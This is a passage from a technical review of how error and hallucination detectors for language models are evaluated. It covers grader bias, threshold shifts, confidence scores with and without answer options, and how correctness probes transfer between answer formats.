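Systematic grading errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, as ROUGE-L did with the full sentence about Stockholm, and a detector tends to give long answers high error scores. The detector's scores will match the grades more often than they should, and its AUROC will be too high. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls this a mutual bias.

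*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the choice of grader can affect a detector's AUROC. One of the detectors it tested was perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. On one set of answers from a Mistral model, the same perplexity scores had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE-L graded the answers and 0.584 when a language model did. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower number. On trivia answers from a Llama model, switching from ROUGE-L to a language model raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789.

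Santilli and colleagues compared seven automatic graders with human labels for 450 answers and found that language models' grades matched the human labels best. When they used answer length as a detector, it was competitive with real detectors if the grader measured word overlap but came last if the grader was a language model. However, they warn that a language model used as both grader and detector may make the same mistakes in both roles.

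A researcher could also pick a grader that favors a particular detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with a simple detector that scores an answer based on its least likely token. It ranked in the top three in 12.5% of their tests with a reference grader, and in 50% when they chose the grader that favored it most. They recommend averaging a detector's results over several graders. Using four roughly halved the random variation, though averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share.

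These comparisons mostly used short answers. Ilia and Aziz expect long answers to be at least as hard to grade, and long answers can also be partly right. Suppose each of the 30 claims in an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A grader who fails any answer containing a mistake would fail 45% of the answers, while one who grades claims separately would mark 2% of the claims wrong. These two error rates for the same text differ by a factor of more than 20.

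### A threshold that no longer fits

Even with perfect grading, a threshold chosen in one format may not suit another. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong answers. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 64%.

| Scores in the new format | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
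|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.92 | 64% | 5% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.92 | 91% | 26% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.92 | 26% | 0.4% |

An upward shift would be noticeable, because false alarms become five times as common. If the scores fall by 1 instead, hardly anyone would complain about false alarms, so the operator might not notice that the detector now misses three-quarters of the errors.

Token probabilities could easily shift when the answer options are removed. If a model puts all its probability on four letters, the most likely letter gets at least 0.25, so the error score can't go above 0.75. Free-form answers don't have this limit. The model may also split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "energy" and "types of energy", even when it is confident in that answer.

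Common evaluation methods can miss this kind of shift. About 60% of the papers in Ilia and Aziz's review used AUROC, which doesn't change under such a shift. AUROC is also the primary measure in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark with 16 detection methods. *HalluScan* (2026) also reports F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong. It chooses the threshold for F1 on separate validation answers. If those answers are in the new format, the threshold moves with the scores, and F1 doesn't reveal the shift.

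### How common the errors are

Precision also depends on how many answers are wrong in the first place. Take the same detector, with a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 5%, and apply it to 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1,856 | 355 | 84% |
| 13% | 832 | 435 | 66% |
| 2% | 128 | 490 | 21% |

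The first two error rates are roughly those of Suzgun and colleagues' chatbots, the first without answer options and the second with them. If nothing else changed, the detector's precision would be higher on the free-form answers because more of them are wrong. But if the detector checks individual claims and only 2% of them are wrong, about four out of five alarms are false.

Error rates can vary this much within a single test. In *HALP*, the share of wrong answers ranged from 5.9% to 46.9% across subject areas. If recall and the false positive rate stayed fixed, precision would range from 44% to 92%, but in practice those rates vary too. One of the study's probes had an AUROC of 0.46, worse than chance, in the area with the most errors, so the high error rate there would not have made it useful.

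Calibration has the same problem. Let *π* be the share of answers that are wrong. In the bell-curve example, the odds that an answer with score *s* is wrong are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\; e^{\,2s-2}$$

An answer exactly at the threshold of 1.645 has a 60% chance of being wrong when 29% of all answers are wrong, a 35% chance when 13% are, and a 7% chance when 2% are.

### False alarms in long answers

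A false positive rate of 5% sounds low, but a long answer gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If an answer contains 30 correct claims and the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

If a detector has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each correct claim, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten correct claims has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. The mistakes are probably not independent, since an unusual topic or writing style may raise the scores of all the claims in an answer together. If the claims always triggered false alarms together, the chance would stay at 5%, so the true figure is likely to be between 5% and 40%.

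Limiting false alarms to 5% of correct 30-claim answers requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per claim, if false alarms on different claims are independent. In the bell-curve example, the threshold would have to rise from 1.645 to about 2.93, which would cut recall on wrong claims from 64% to 18%.

Keeping the old threshold and flagging any answer with at least one alarm doesn't work either. It would flag 92% of the answers with one wrong claim and 29 correct ones, but also 79% of the answers with no errors.

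Some detectors might instead score a whole answer by its highest claim score. In the bell-curve example, the highest of 30 scores from correct claims averages 2.04. The score of a single wrong claim averages 2, so a 30-claim answer without any mistakes would typically look about as suspicious as a wrong answer with one claim.

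## Confidence scores with and without answer options

Researchers can compute token probability, agreement among samples, stated confidence and the true/false score for both multiple-choice and free-form answers, but some of these scores measure different things in the two formats. This is another reason a threshold can stop working in the new format.

### Probabilities of letters and phrases

When a model answers a four-option question, it assigns a probability to each of the four letters, and these sum to one (after rescaling, if other tokens get a little of the probability). If the letter for "energy" gets 0.9, the letters for "fuel", "matter" and "electricity" get 0.1 between them, so the 0.9 measures only how likely "energy" is relative to those three options.

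The belief that language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions comes largely from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of exams. The probabilities that the largest models gave each answer letter closely matched how often that letter was right, even on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

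The result depended on showing the model the lettered options before it answered and using the probability of a single letter as the score. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

The models were also mostly raw language models without chatbot training. A chatbot version looked badly calibrated until Kadavath and colleagues flattened its probabilities by dividing the underlying scores by 2.5. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same problem in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, they compared raw and chatbot versions of six open models on MMLU. The average ECE of the letter probabilities was 0.06 for the raw versions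 and 0.22 for the chatbots. So the 2022 finding doesn't hold for the models most people use, even on multiple-choice questions.

Kadavath and colleagues did not expect models to be as well calibrated without a list of options, because a model can word one answer in many ways. It might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In the science example, suppose a model gives "energy" a probability of 0.4, "types of energy" 0.3, "they are all energy" 0.2 and "waves" 0.1. The right idea gets 0.9 in total, but the most likely reply gets only 0.4. If the model split the 0.9 evenly among ten wordings, each would get 0.09, and the wrong answer, "waves", would be the most likely reply.

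Length lowers an answer's probability further, unless the researcher normalizes for it by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. But the normalized scores of competing answers no longer have to sum to one. For example, two different two-token answers could each have a probability of 0.49, which would give both a score of 0.7.

Averaging also hides a single low-probability token. Suppose a model wrongly dates Joule's work to the 1740s, and the token for the decade has a probability of 0.2 while every other token has 0.99. The normalized score is 0.84 if the sentence has ten tokens and 0.94 if it has thirty, so the same mistake is harder to detect in the longer sentence.

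### The prompt before the answer

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect on short free-form answers. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, and requested a best guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept each answer and its grade fixed and computed the answer's length-normalized probability, changing only the text in front of it.

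When the answers were scored after the bare question, their scores averaged 0.15 and had a mean AUROC of 0.568, which is little better than chance. When the same answers were scored after the prompt that had produced them, the scores averaged 0.73 and the AUROC was 0.757. The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. A detector that flags every answer with a score below 0.5 would probably flag most of the answers after the bare question, but few after the original prompt.

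Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Putting that instruction before the answers was enough alone to raise the AUROC to 0.722. A chatbot given only a question probably tends to begin a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to any bare phrase, right or wrong. Also asking the model for its confidence barely changed the ranking.

The average ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308), even though the scores were usually too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the original prompt. Within a single combination of model and dataset, the ECE changed by 0.287 on average between the two prompts.

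Kim and Kang repeated the experiment with options on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU. The changes were much smaller:

| Average change when the score is read after the original prompt instead | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, starting from the bare question | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Free text, starting from a request for a short guess | 0.113 | 0.050 |
| Multiple choice, starting from a request for a letter | 0.071 | 0.043 |

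The fourfold difference between 0.287 and 0.071 overstates how much more stable multiple choice is. The multiple-choice prompt already required a letter-only reply, so its closest counterpart is the free-text prompt that asked for a short guess. Compared with that prompt, multiple choice has a modest advantage in calibration and almost none in ranking. Qwen3.5-9B alone accounts for most of the multiple-choice change in ECE, and without it the average change is 0.027.

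Part of the apparent effect of answer options therefore comes from clear instructions. Researchers routinely give such instructions for multiple-choice questions because they need a letter to grade. For free-form answers they have to choose a prompt, and Kim and Kang found published studies that don't fully specify the prompts they used.

The prompt matters even more if a detector scores answers that the model didn't write under that prompt. Kim and Kang compared pairs of answers by the same model to the same question, one written under the original prompt and one in response to a request for a short guess. When both were scored after the bare question, their average scores differed by 0.008. When both were scored after the original prompt, the answers written under it scored 0.187 higher on average. A threshold set on answers the model wrote under the original prompt would therefore be too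 strict for other answers.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

In multiple choice, sampling many answers adds little if the model answers without reasoning first. If a researcher samples the letter a thousand times from the model's unaltered probabilities, each letter will appear about as often as its probability predicts, so token probability and agreement among samples estimate the same number. The two measures differ if the model reasons before answering, because each letter's probability then depends on the particular reasoning that preceded it.

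In free text, agreement can undo the division among wordings, provided that someone groups the replies by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p_k* is the share of group *k*. The original version computes this share from the probabilities of the sampled replies, but this example uses simple counts. Suppose ten replies to the science question are "energy" four times, "types of energy" three times, "they are all energy" once and "waves" twice. If every wording is its own group, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.28. If the three wordings for energy form one group, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. A multiple-choice question would give the same entropy if the model chose one letter eight times and another twice.

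The entropy depends on how the judge groups the answers. If the judge counted "types of energy" as a separate answer, the shares would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the entropy would be 1.03, so one questionable decision would double the apparent uncertainty.

Grouping replies by meaning can't help when several different answers are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about painkillers. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of 20 replies correctly name acetaminophen. The other asks for any over-the-counter drug for a headache, and 18 of 20 replies are again right, but 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. Agreement on acetaminophen falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If the two wrong replies to each question agree with each other, semantic entropy rises from 0.33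 to 0.90, although the model is right equally often.

Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Most follow a template such as naming one person who won a given award between two years, and a wider range of years allows more right answers. This keeps the questions otherwise similar. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose with the number of right answers while the confidence scores fell:

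| | Average, one right answer | Average, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 62% | | |
| Agreement | 51% | 36% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy (as a confidence) | 61% | 45% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Token probability (perplexity) | 78% | 71% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 92% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| True/false score | 79% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.67 |

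Agreement nearly matched accuracy when a question had one right answer, but was 26 points below it when there were six. Wang, Ni and colleagues describe scores from follow-up questions, such as true/false questions, as more stable than scores computed while the model answers. Their average level is more stable, but the AUROC of the true/false score fell by about 0.06 on the mixed questions, slightly more than the AUROC of agreement did.

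The effect was stronger in more knowledgeable models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by about 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by about 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model has learned more of the right answers and alternates among them. Single-answer multiple choice can't reveal this problem, since only one of the listed options is right. A detector based on agreement could therefore pass a multiple-choice test but flag good free-form suggestions for treating a headache as errors.

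Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled replies instead of scoring only the top one. This method had an AUROC of 0.77 on the mixed questions, the best of the methods they compared. But the total can be just as high when a model's probability is split between a right answer and a wrong one as when it is split between two right answers.

### Agreement as a measure of calibration

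Researchers can compute an ECE for free text without the model's probabilities by using agreement between sampled answers as the confidence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They draw 50 answers per question, have a language model group them by meaning, and take the most common group as the model's answer. The confidence is the share of answers in that group, which they compare with the answer's grade using the usual ECE bins.

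Using the same samples to choose the largest group and measure its share makes the confidence too high. For example, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common answer in ten samples will have an average share of 0.62, though its true share is 0.5. Wang, Xiao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. The correction lowered the ECE for all 15 combinations of five commercial models and three benchmarks, but only by 0.006 to 0.020.

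The corrected agreement score had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the ECE was 0.18 for the corrected score and 0.52 for stated confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test, the corrected score had the higher ECE, 0.35 compared with 0.20. The model answered 48% of the questions correctly, but its uncorrected agreement averaged 0.84.

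The exception shows the limit of relying on agreement among a model's answers, in any format. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, even the best of the five models had a corrected ECE of 0.44.

### Stated confidence

A model can rate its confidence on the same scale whether its answer is a letter or a phrase, so the score doesn't depend on the answer's length in tokens. These scores need not behave like probabilities, however. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about each of the four options of an MMLU question separately. At most one option can be right, so the four confidences should sum to no more than 100%. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on whether they used the true/false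 question, a percentage or a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

Letter probabilities sum to 1 across the answer options, so a probability of 0.6 for one option leaves 0.4 for the others. The confidence percentages a model states for different answers don't have to sum to 100%. In multiple choice, a researcher can detect this flaw by adding up the stated confidences for all the options. The flaw is harder to detect in free text because nobody can list all the possible answers.

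Free-form answers also vary in wording, which can change a model's confidence. Kim and Kang supplied answers to TriviaQA questions and had models state a confidence in each. The standard form of the right answer got 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative form, but only 0.074 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. With the alternative form, the right answer got slightly less confidence than the wrong one. Wording thus affected confidence more than correctness did, at least for these small models. In multiple choice, the exam's author fixes the wording of every option, so this variation never arises.

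The best way to ask a model how confident it is may also depend on the answer format. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty about the question. A person who finds a question hard might still be sure of an answer after ruling out the other options. Across five models and six benchmarks, asking about confidence in the answer worked better for multiple-choice questions, while asking about uncertainty about the question gave better calibration for open-ended ones.

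The detailed results they give for three models and three benchmarks are less tidy. Each cell shows the ECE when asking about the question, followed by the ECE when asking about the answer:

| | Multiple choice (ComparisonQA) | Yes/no (StrategyQA) | Open-ended mathematics (MATH-Perturb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.089 / 0.036 | 0.079 / 0.103 | 0.521 / 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.224 / 0.195 | 0.283 / 0.226 | 0.587 / 0.609 |
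| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.331 / 0.326 | 0.247 / 0.261 | 0.473 / 0.480 |

The multiple-choice and mathematics columns fit the pattern, but two of the three models show the reverse on the yes/no questions. On mathematics, the choice of question changes the ECE by at most 0.022, and both versions are off by about half the scale. The formats also use different datasets, so differences in subject matter could explain the pattern. Zong and colleagues' explanation, based on elimination, is plausible, but testing it would require asking the same questions with and without options.

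### Asking whether the answer is true

The true/false question turns any proposed answer, even a whole paragraph, into a choice between two lettered options. The model only has to produce a letter, so its probability is no longer divided among different wordings.

The answer that the model has to judge differs between formats. Kadavath and colleagues first had models judge options from existing exams, with one right and one randomly chosen wrong option per question. Their largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. When the models judged their own free-form answers without any examples, they were poorly calibrated and typically gave scores close to 50%.

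They suggest that a model's own answers are harder to judge because they are near the limit of what it rates as plausible. A randomly chosen wrong option may be obviously wrong, but a model's own mistake is an answer it rated likely enough to produce. In support of this, they found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily. The share of right answers also differed, since it was exactly half in the exam version but depended on the model's accuracy in the free-form version.

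Putting 20 judged examples in the prompt made the free-form scores reasonably well calibrated but improved the ranking much less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short answers, but it helped less on program code and worked mathematics solutions, where two samples are harder to compare.

Models also judge an answer differently depending on who seems to have given it. Chat systems label each part of a conversation as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers under each label and asked for a confidence. The table shows how much higher the confidence and the ECE were when the answer carried the model's label, averaged over six models:

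| | MMLU with options: confidence | ECE | MMLU without options: confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false question | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.075 | +0.063 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.165 | +0.148 |
| Verbal scale | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.196 | +0.181 |

The bias has the same direction with and without answer options, and few other findings about confidence scores have direct support in both formats. The students in Hansson and colleagues' study were likewise less overconfident about intervals that other people had produced.

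The two tests covered different kinds of answers, so the smaller differences without options don't show that free text reduces the bias. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers labeled each option in turn as the model's answer, including three wrong ones that it might never have chosen, whereas the open-ended questions had no list of options to label.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model for a confidence score. This usually improved calibration in both formats and requires no training, but it doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

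### Which scores keep their meaning

The true/false score is the most comparable across formats, because in both the model answers the same question with one of two letters. Stated confidence is the next most comparable, because the request is the same, but in free text the reply also depends on how the model worded its answer. For both scores, good calibration on exam options is weak evidence of good calibration on the model's own answers.

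Agreement between free-form replies means something similar to agreement between multiple-choice answers if the question has one right answer and the judge groups the replies correctly. For a request such as "suggest a painkiller", agreement measures how varied the model's suggestions are, and variety doesn't indicate error because several suggestions can be acceptable.

Token probability measures different things in the two formats. With answer options, it is the share of probability that one letter receives among the few options. In free text, it is how predictable the tokens in one wording are, on average, given the prompt. It can still rank answers well, but 0.7 in one format need not mean the same thing as 0.7 in the other.

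The scores whose meaning changes least when answer options are removed aren't the best at finding errors. On the MACE questions with one right answer, the true/false score had an AUROC of 0.73 and stated confidence had 0.58, while agreement and token probability reached about 0.80. Someone who picks a score because it means the same thing in both formats may therefore miss more errors.

The same care applies to published calibration errors. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested a training method on both formats. They computed the ECE from letter probabilities for multiple choice and used Sem-ECE for free text, where the ordinary version doesn't apply. Before any of their training, the four models had these errors:

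| | Several exams with options (ECE) | TriviaQA in free text (Sem-ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.142 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.074 |

Vicuna looks like the best calibrated of the four models with answer options and the worst without them. The format may be responsible, but the questions and the confidence score also changed. The score was the probability of a letter with options and the agreement among sampled answers without them.

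## Correctness classifiers moved between formats

A classifier trained only on multiple-choice letters may have learned something that helps only with letters. Researchers can check this by training on one format and testing on another, but they have rarely held everything else fixed.

### MMLU with and without its options

In the most direct test, from 2024, Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on answers in one format and applied them to answers in the other. They used MMLU in its original multiple-choice form and in the version that keeps the question stems but removes the options. The models were LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each, all now several generations old.

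Their simplest classifier was a frozen probe, the small neural network that reads the last layer of an unchanged language model.

Training the other classifier in the transfer test also changed the language model, through LoRA. The prompt asks whether the proposed answer is correct and offers "i" for no and "ii" for yes. Training raises the probability of the numeral that matches the grade, and the probability of "ii" is used as the confidence. Adding a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original reduced the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11 but barely changed the AUROC (0.70 without the penalty and 0.72 with it).

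When the format stayed the same, the frozen probe beat the untrained scores on multiple choice, but only classifiers that changed the model's activations did well on free-form answers.

Transfer from multiple choice to free-form answers was harder than transfer the other way. The frozen probe transferred poorly in this direction. The tuned classifier did almost as well as one trained in the test format, and after training only on multiple choice, it beat a frozen probe trained on free-form answers. Kapoor and colleagues show these results in a bar chart without exact figures, so "almost as well" is approximate.

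The comparison is fair because both classifiers were tested on the same answers, so lucky guesses and other quirks of a format limit them equally. But the tuned classifier differed from the frozen probe in both its training, which changed the model's activations, and its prompt, which asked the model to judge the answer. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the tuned classifier's better results.

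Asking the model whether an answer is correct might itself matter a good deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The model read either the statement alone or a prompt that first asked "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two versions produced probes with almost unrelated weights. Asking the question also improved some transfers. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic worked poorly on simple facts without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. If asking the model to judge an answer produces similar activations across different material, it may have helped Kapoor and colleagues' classifier transfer between formats.

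Grading is the other weak point. An answer key graded the multiple-choice answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-form ones. To check it, Kapoor and colleagues graded LLaMA-2 13B's answers in five subjects themselves and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy according to each automatic grader:

| Grader | World religions | Philosophy | Anatomy | Chemistry | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
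| Word match | 21.6 | 22.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The numbers are differences in percentage points. They understate how many individual grades were wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A grader that wrongly passed ten answers and wrongly failed ten others would show a difference of zero.

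Random grading mistakes can't explain why the move to free-form answers was harder, because they pull every AUROC toward 0.5 and would make the gap between two classifiers on free-form answers look smaller than it is. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, because a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's grades can learn to reproduce them and score higher when GPT-3.5 also grades the test. A classifier trained on a multiple-choice answer key doesn't have this advantage, so some of its shortfall might come from the grader. Human grades for the free-form test answers would show how much.

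Kapoor and colleagues also applied tuned classifiers to programming tasks, which differ from the training questions in subject and form. For Mistral 7B, which solved 27.4% of the tasks, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the untrained true/false score. For LLaMA-2 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.80, but the ECE got slightly worse, from 0.41 to 0.46. This model solved only 3.2% of the tasks, so the classifier's confidence must have averaged close to 50%, which is far too high, even though it ranked the programs fairly well.

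### From short answers to long ones

Obeso and colleagues tested a different change of format, from answers of a few words to answers of several paragraphs. Their grader gives every token in an entity the same label. This is a problem for training because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last token may be wrong.

They therefore used two training objectives. One scores every token against its label, and the other scores only the highest-rated token in each entity. Training starts with the first and gradually shifts to the second, so the probe learns to react strongly to one informative token instead of weakly to all of them. At test time, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. A short answer is scored as a single entity, so the unit being graded is much the same in both formats, which avoids comparing a score for a claim with a score for a whole page.

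The transfer test compared linear probes trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, with probes trained only on LongFact, whose prompts ask for detailed factual accounts. All the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of the probes trained on short ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 below those trained on long ones. Training on more short answers improved these probes but did not close the gap.

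A loss of 0.10 is about the size of the gap between Obeso and colleagues' main linear probe for this model, which had an AUROC of 0.85 on LongFact, and perplexity, which had 0.76 and needs no training. The comparison is rough because the main probe had more varied training data than the probes in the transfer test. But it suggests that a probe trained only on short answers may check long ones about as well as perplexity does.

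This experiment doesn't test multiple choice, since both kinds of answer are free text. The datasets also differ in more than length. Unlike TriviaQA questions, LongFact prompts ask for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. The labels for long answers are probably noisier too. In a sample of 50 entities, a person agreed with 84% of the automatic labels.

Obeso and colleagues ran the test only with linear probes. They expect LoRA classifiers to show the same pattern, because they attribute it to the training data, not the probe's capacity. They may be right, but the tuned classifier in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment transferred between formats much better than the frozen one, so LoRA classifiers should be tested separately.

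Their main probes, trained on both long and short answers, also detected errors on MATH, even though its solutions contain few names or dates to check. Scoring each solution by its highest-scoring token, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.86 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Semantic entropy did about as well on the smaller model (0.85) but worse on the larger one (0.79).

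### From fixed labels to trivia questions

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a probe appears to transfer very well from a fixed set of answers to free text. The fixed-answer task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A probe trained on MNLI had an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, which has free-text answers, while a probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI. The fixed-label task therefore seems to produce the better detector, the opposite of what Kapoor and colleagues found for multiple choice.

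However, the probe predicted whether the model would judge its answer correct, not whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to verify the answer with "Y" or "N". The probe read the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model had seen the request to verify, and predicted which letter the model would write.

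After the verdict, the model gave a second answer, and another set of probes predicted whether that one was correct. Here are the AUROCs for both targets:

| What the probe predicts | TriviaQA only | MNLI only | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its first answer | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Whether the second answer is right | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

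Classifiers trained to predict correctness in one format did barely better than chance in the other, whichever format they were trained on. These results are for second answers. Error detectors would normally predict the correctness of the first answer, which the transfer results don't include.

The verdict is a poor substitute for correctness. On TriviaQA, Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so the verdict would catch about a third of the mistakes with very few false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.74 for the model's stated confidence and 0.76 for its token probabilities. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness.

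Besides their answer format, the two tasks also differ in the skills they test. MNLI requires judging how two sentences are related, while TriviaQA requires recalling facts. Kumaran and colleagues used only MNLI's neutral items because Gemma accepted nearly all of its answers to the other items, which left almost no variation in its verdicts to predict.

Another of their experiments bears on detectors that researchers validate with an exam's own wrong options. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions, and Gemma had to verify them:

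| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible | 31% |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

A model that rejects nearly every wrong option in a multiple-choice exam may still accept most of its own mistakes. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' suggestion that a model has more trouble judging its own answers. A classifier that relies on the same internal judgement would appear much more accurate on supplied options than on answers the model writes.

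### How transfer can succeed in one direction

All three experiments found better transfer in one direction than in the other. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activations contain two independent signals. On signal A, wrong answers average two standard deviations higher than right ones in both formats. Signal B separates them by four standard deviations in multiple choice but is noise in free text. The best linear probe for multiple choice then gives B twice as much weight as A, while the best one for free text gives B no weight.

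| Training answers | AUROC with options | AUROC without options |
|---|---|---|
| With options | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Without options | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe trained with options is almost perfect when the options are present, but without them, noise from B masks much of the signal from A. The probe trained on free text is somewhat less accurate on multiple choice but works equally well in both formats. Someone who compared the two only on multiple-choice answers would choose the first probe, although the second is better for a chatbot.

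Kapoor and colleagues' results fit this pattern, and signal B could plausibly be one of several cues. For example, an option may look out of place beside the others, or the activations may reflect how easily the model matched its choice to a letter. Nobody has shown that their probe used such cues.

Under the model, the better training data depends on which dataset contains signals that the other lacks, so free text need not be better. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probe trained on the fixed-label task transferred better than the one trained on TriviaQA. They suggest that the fixed-label probe had found a general signal of evaluation, while the TriviaQA probe relied on something specific to trivia.

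### Different directions for different tasks

A more pessimistic explanation is that language models have a separate signal of correctness for each kind of task and no general one. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). The datasets cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and the models answered every question in free text.

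Probes transferred well among TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions, but not between those and biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets at once did not work well on the seventh, and neither did a more elaborate classifier that could send each answer to one of 16 small networks. A classifier can therefore fail on new questions even when the format hardly changes. If a detector validated on an exam does badly in a chatbot, the change of format may not be the cause.

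To explain these failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, one of the pairs that transferred best, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well the probes transferred, which accounts for 35% of the variation in transfer.

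"Orthogonal" is too strong for many of these pairs. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.3 would be low for two versions of the same probe but far above what unrelated directions would produce.

Low similarity doesn't rule out good transfer either. Kumaran and colleagues' two verdict probes had a similarity of only 0.13, yet one of them reached 0.93 on the other's task. A probe can transfer well if its direction separates the new answers, even if another direction would separate them better. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why one probe works on the other's task but not the reverse. In the invented example, it is 0.45 both ways.

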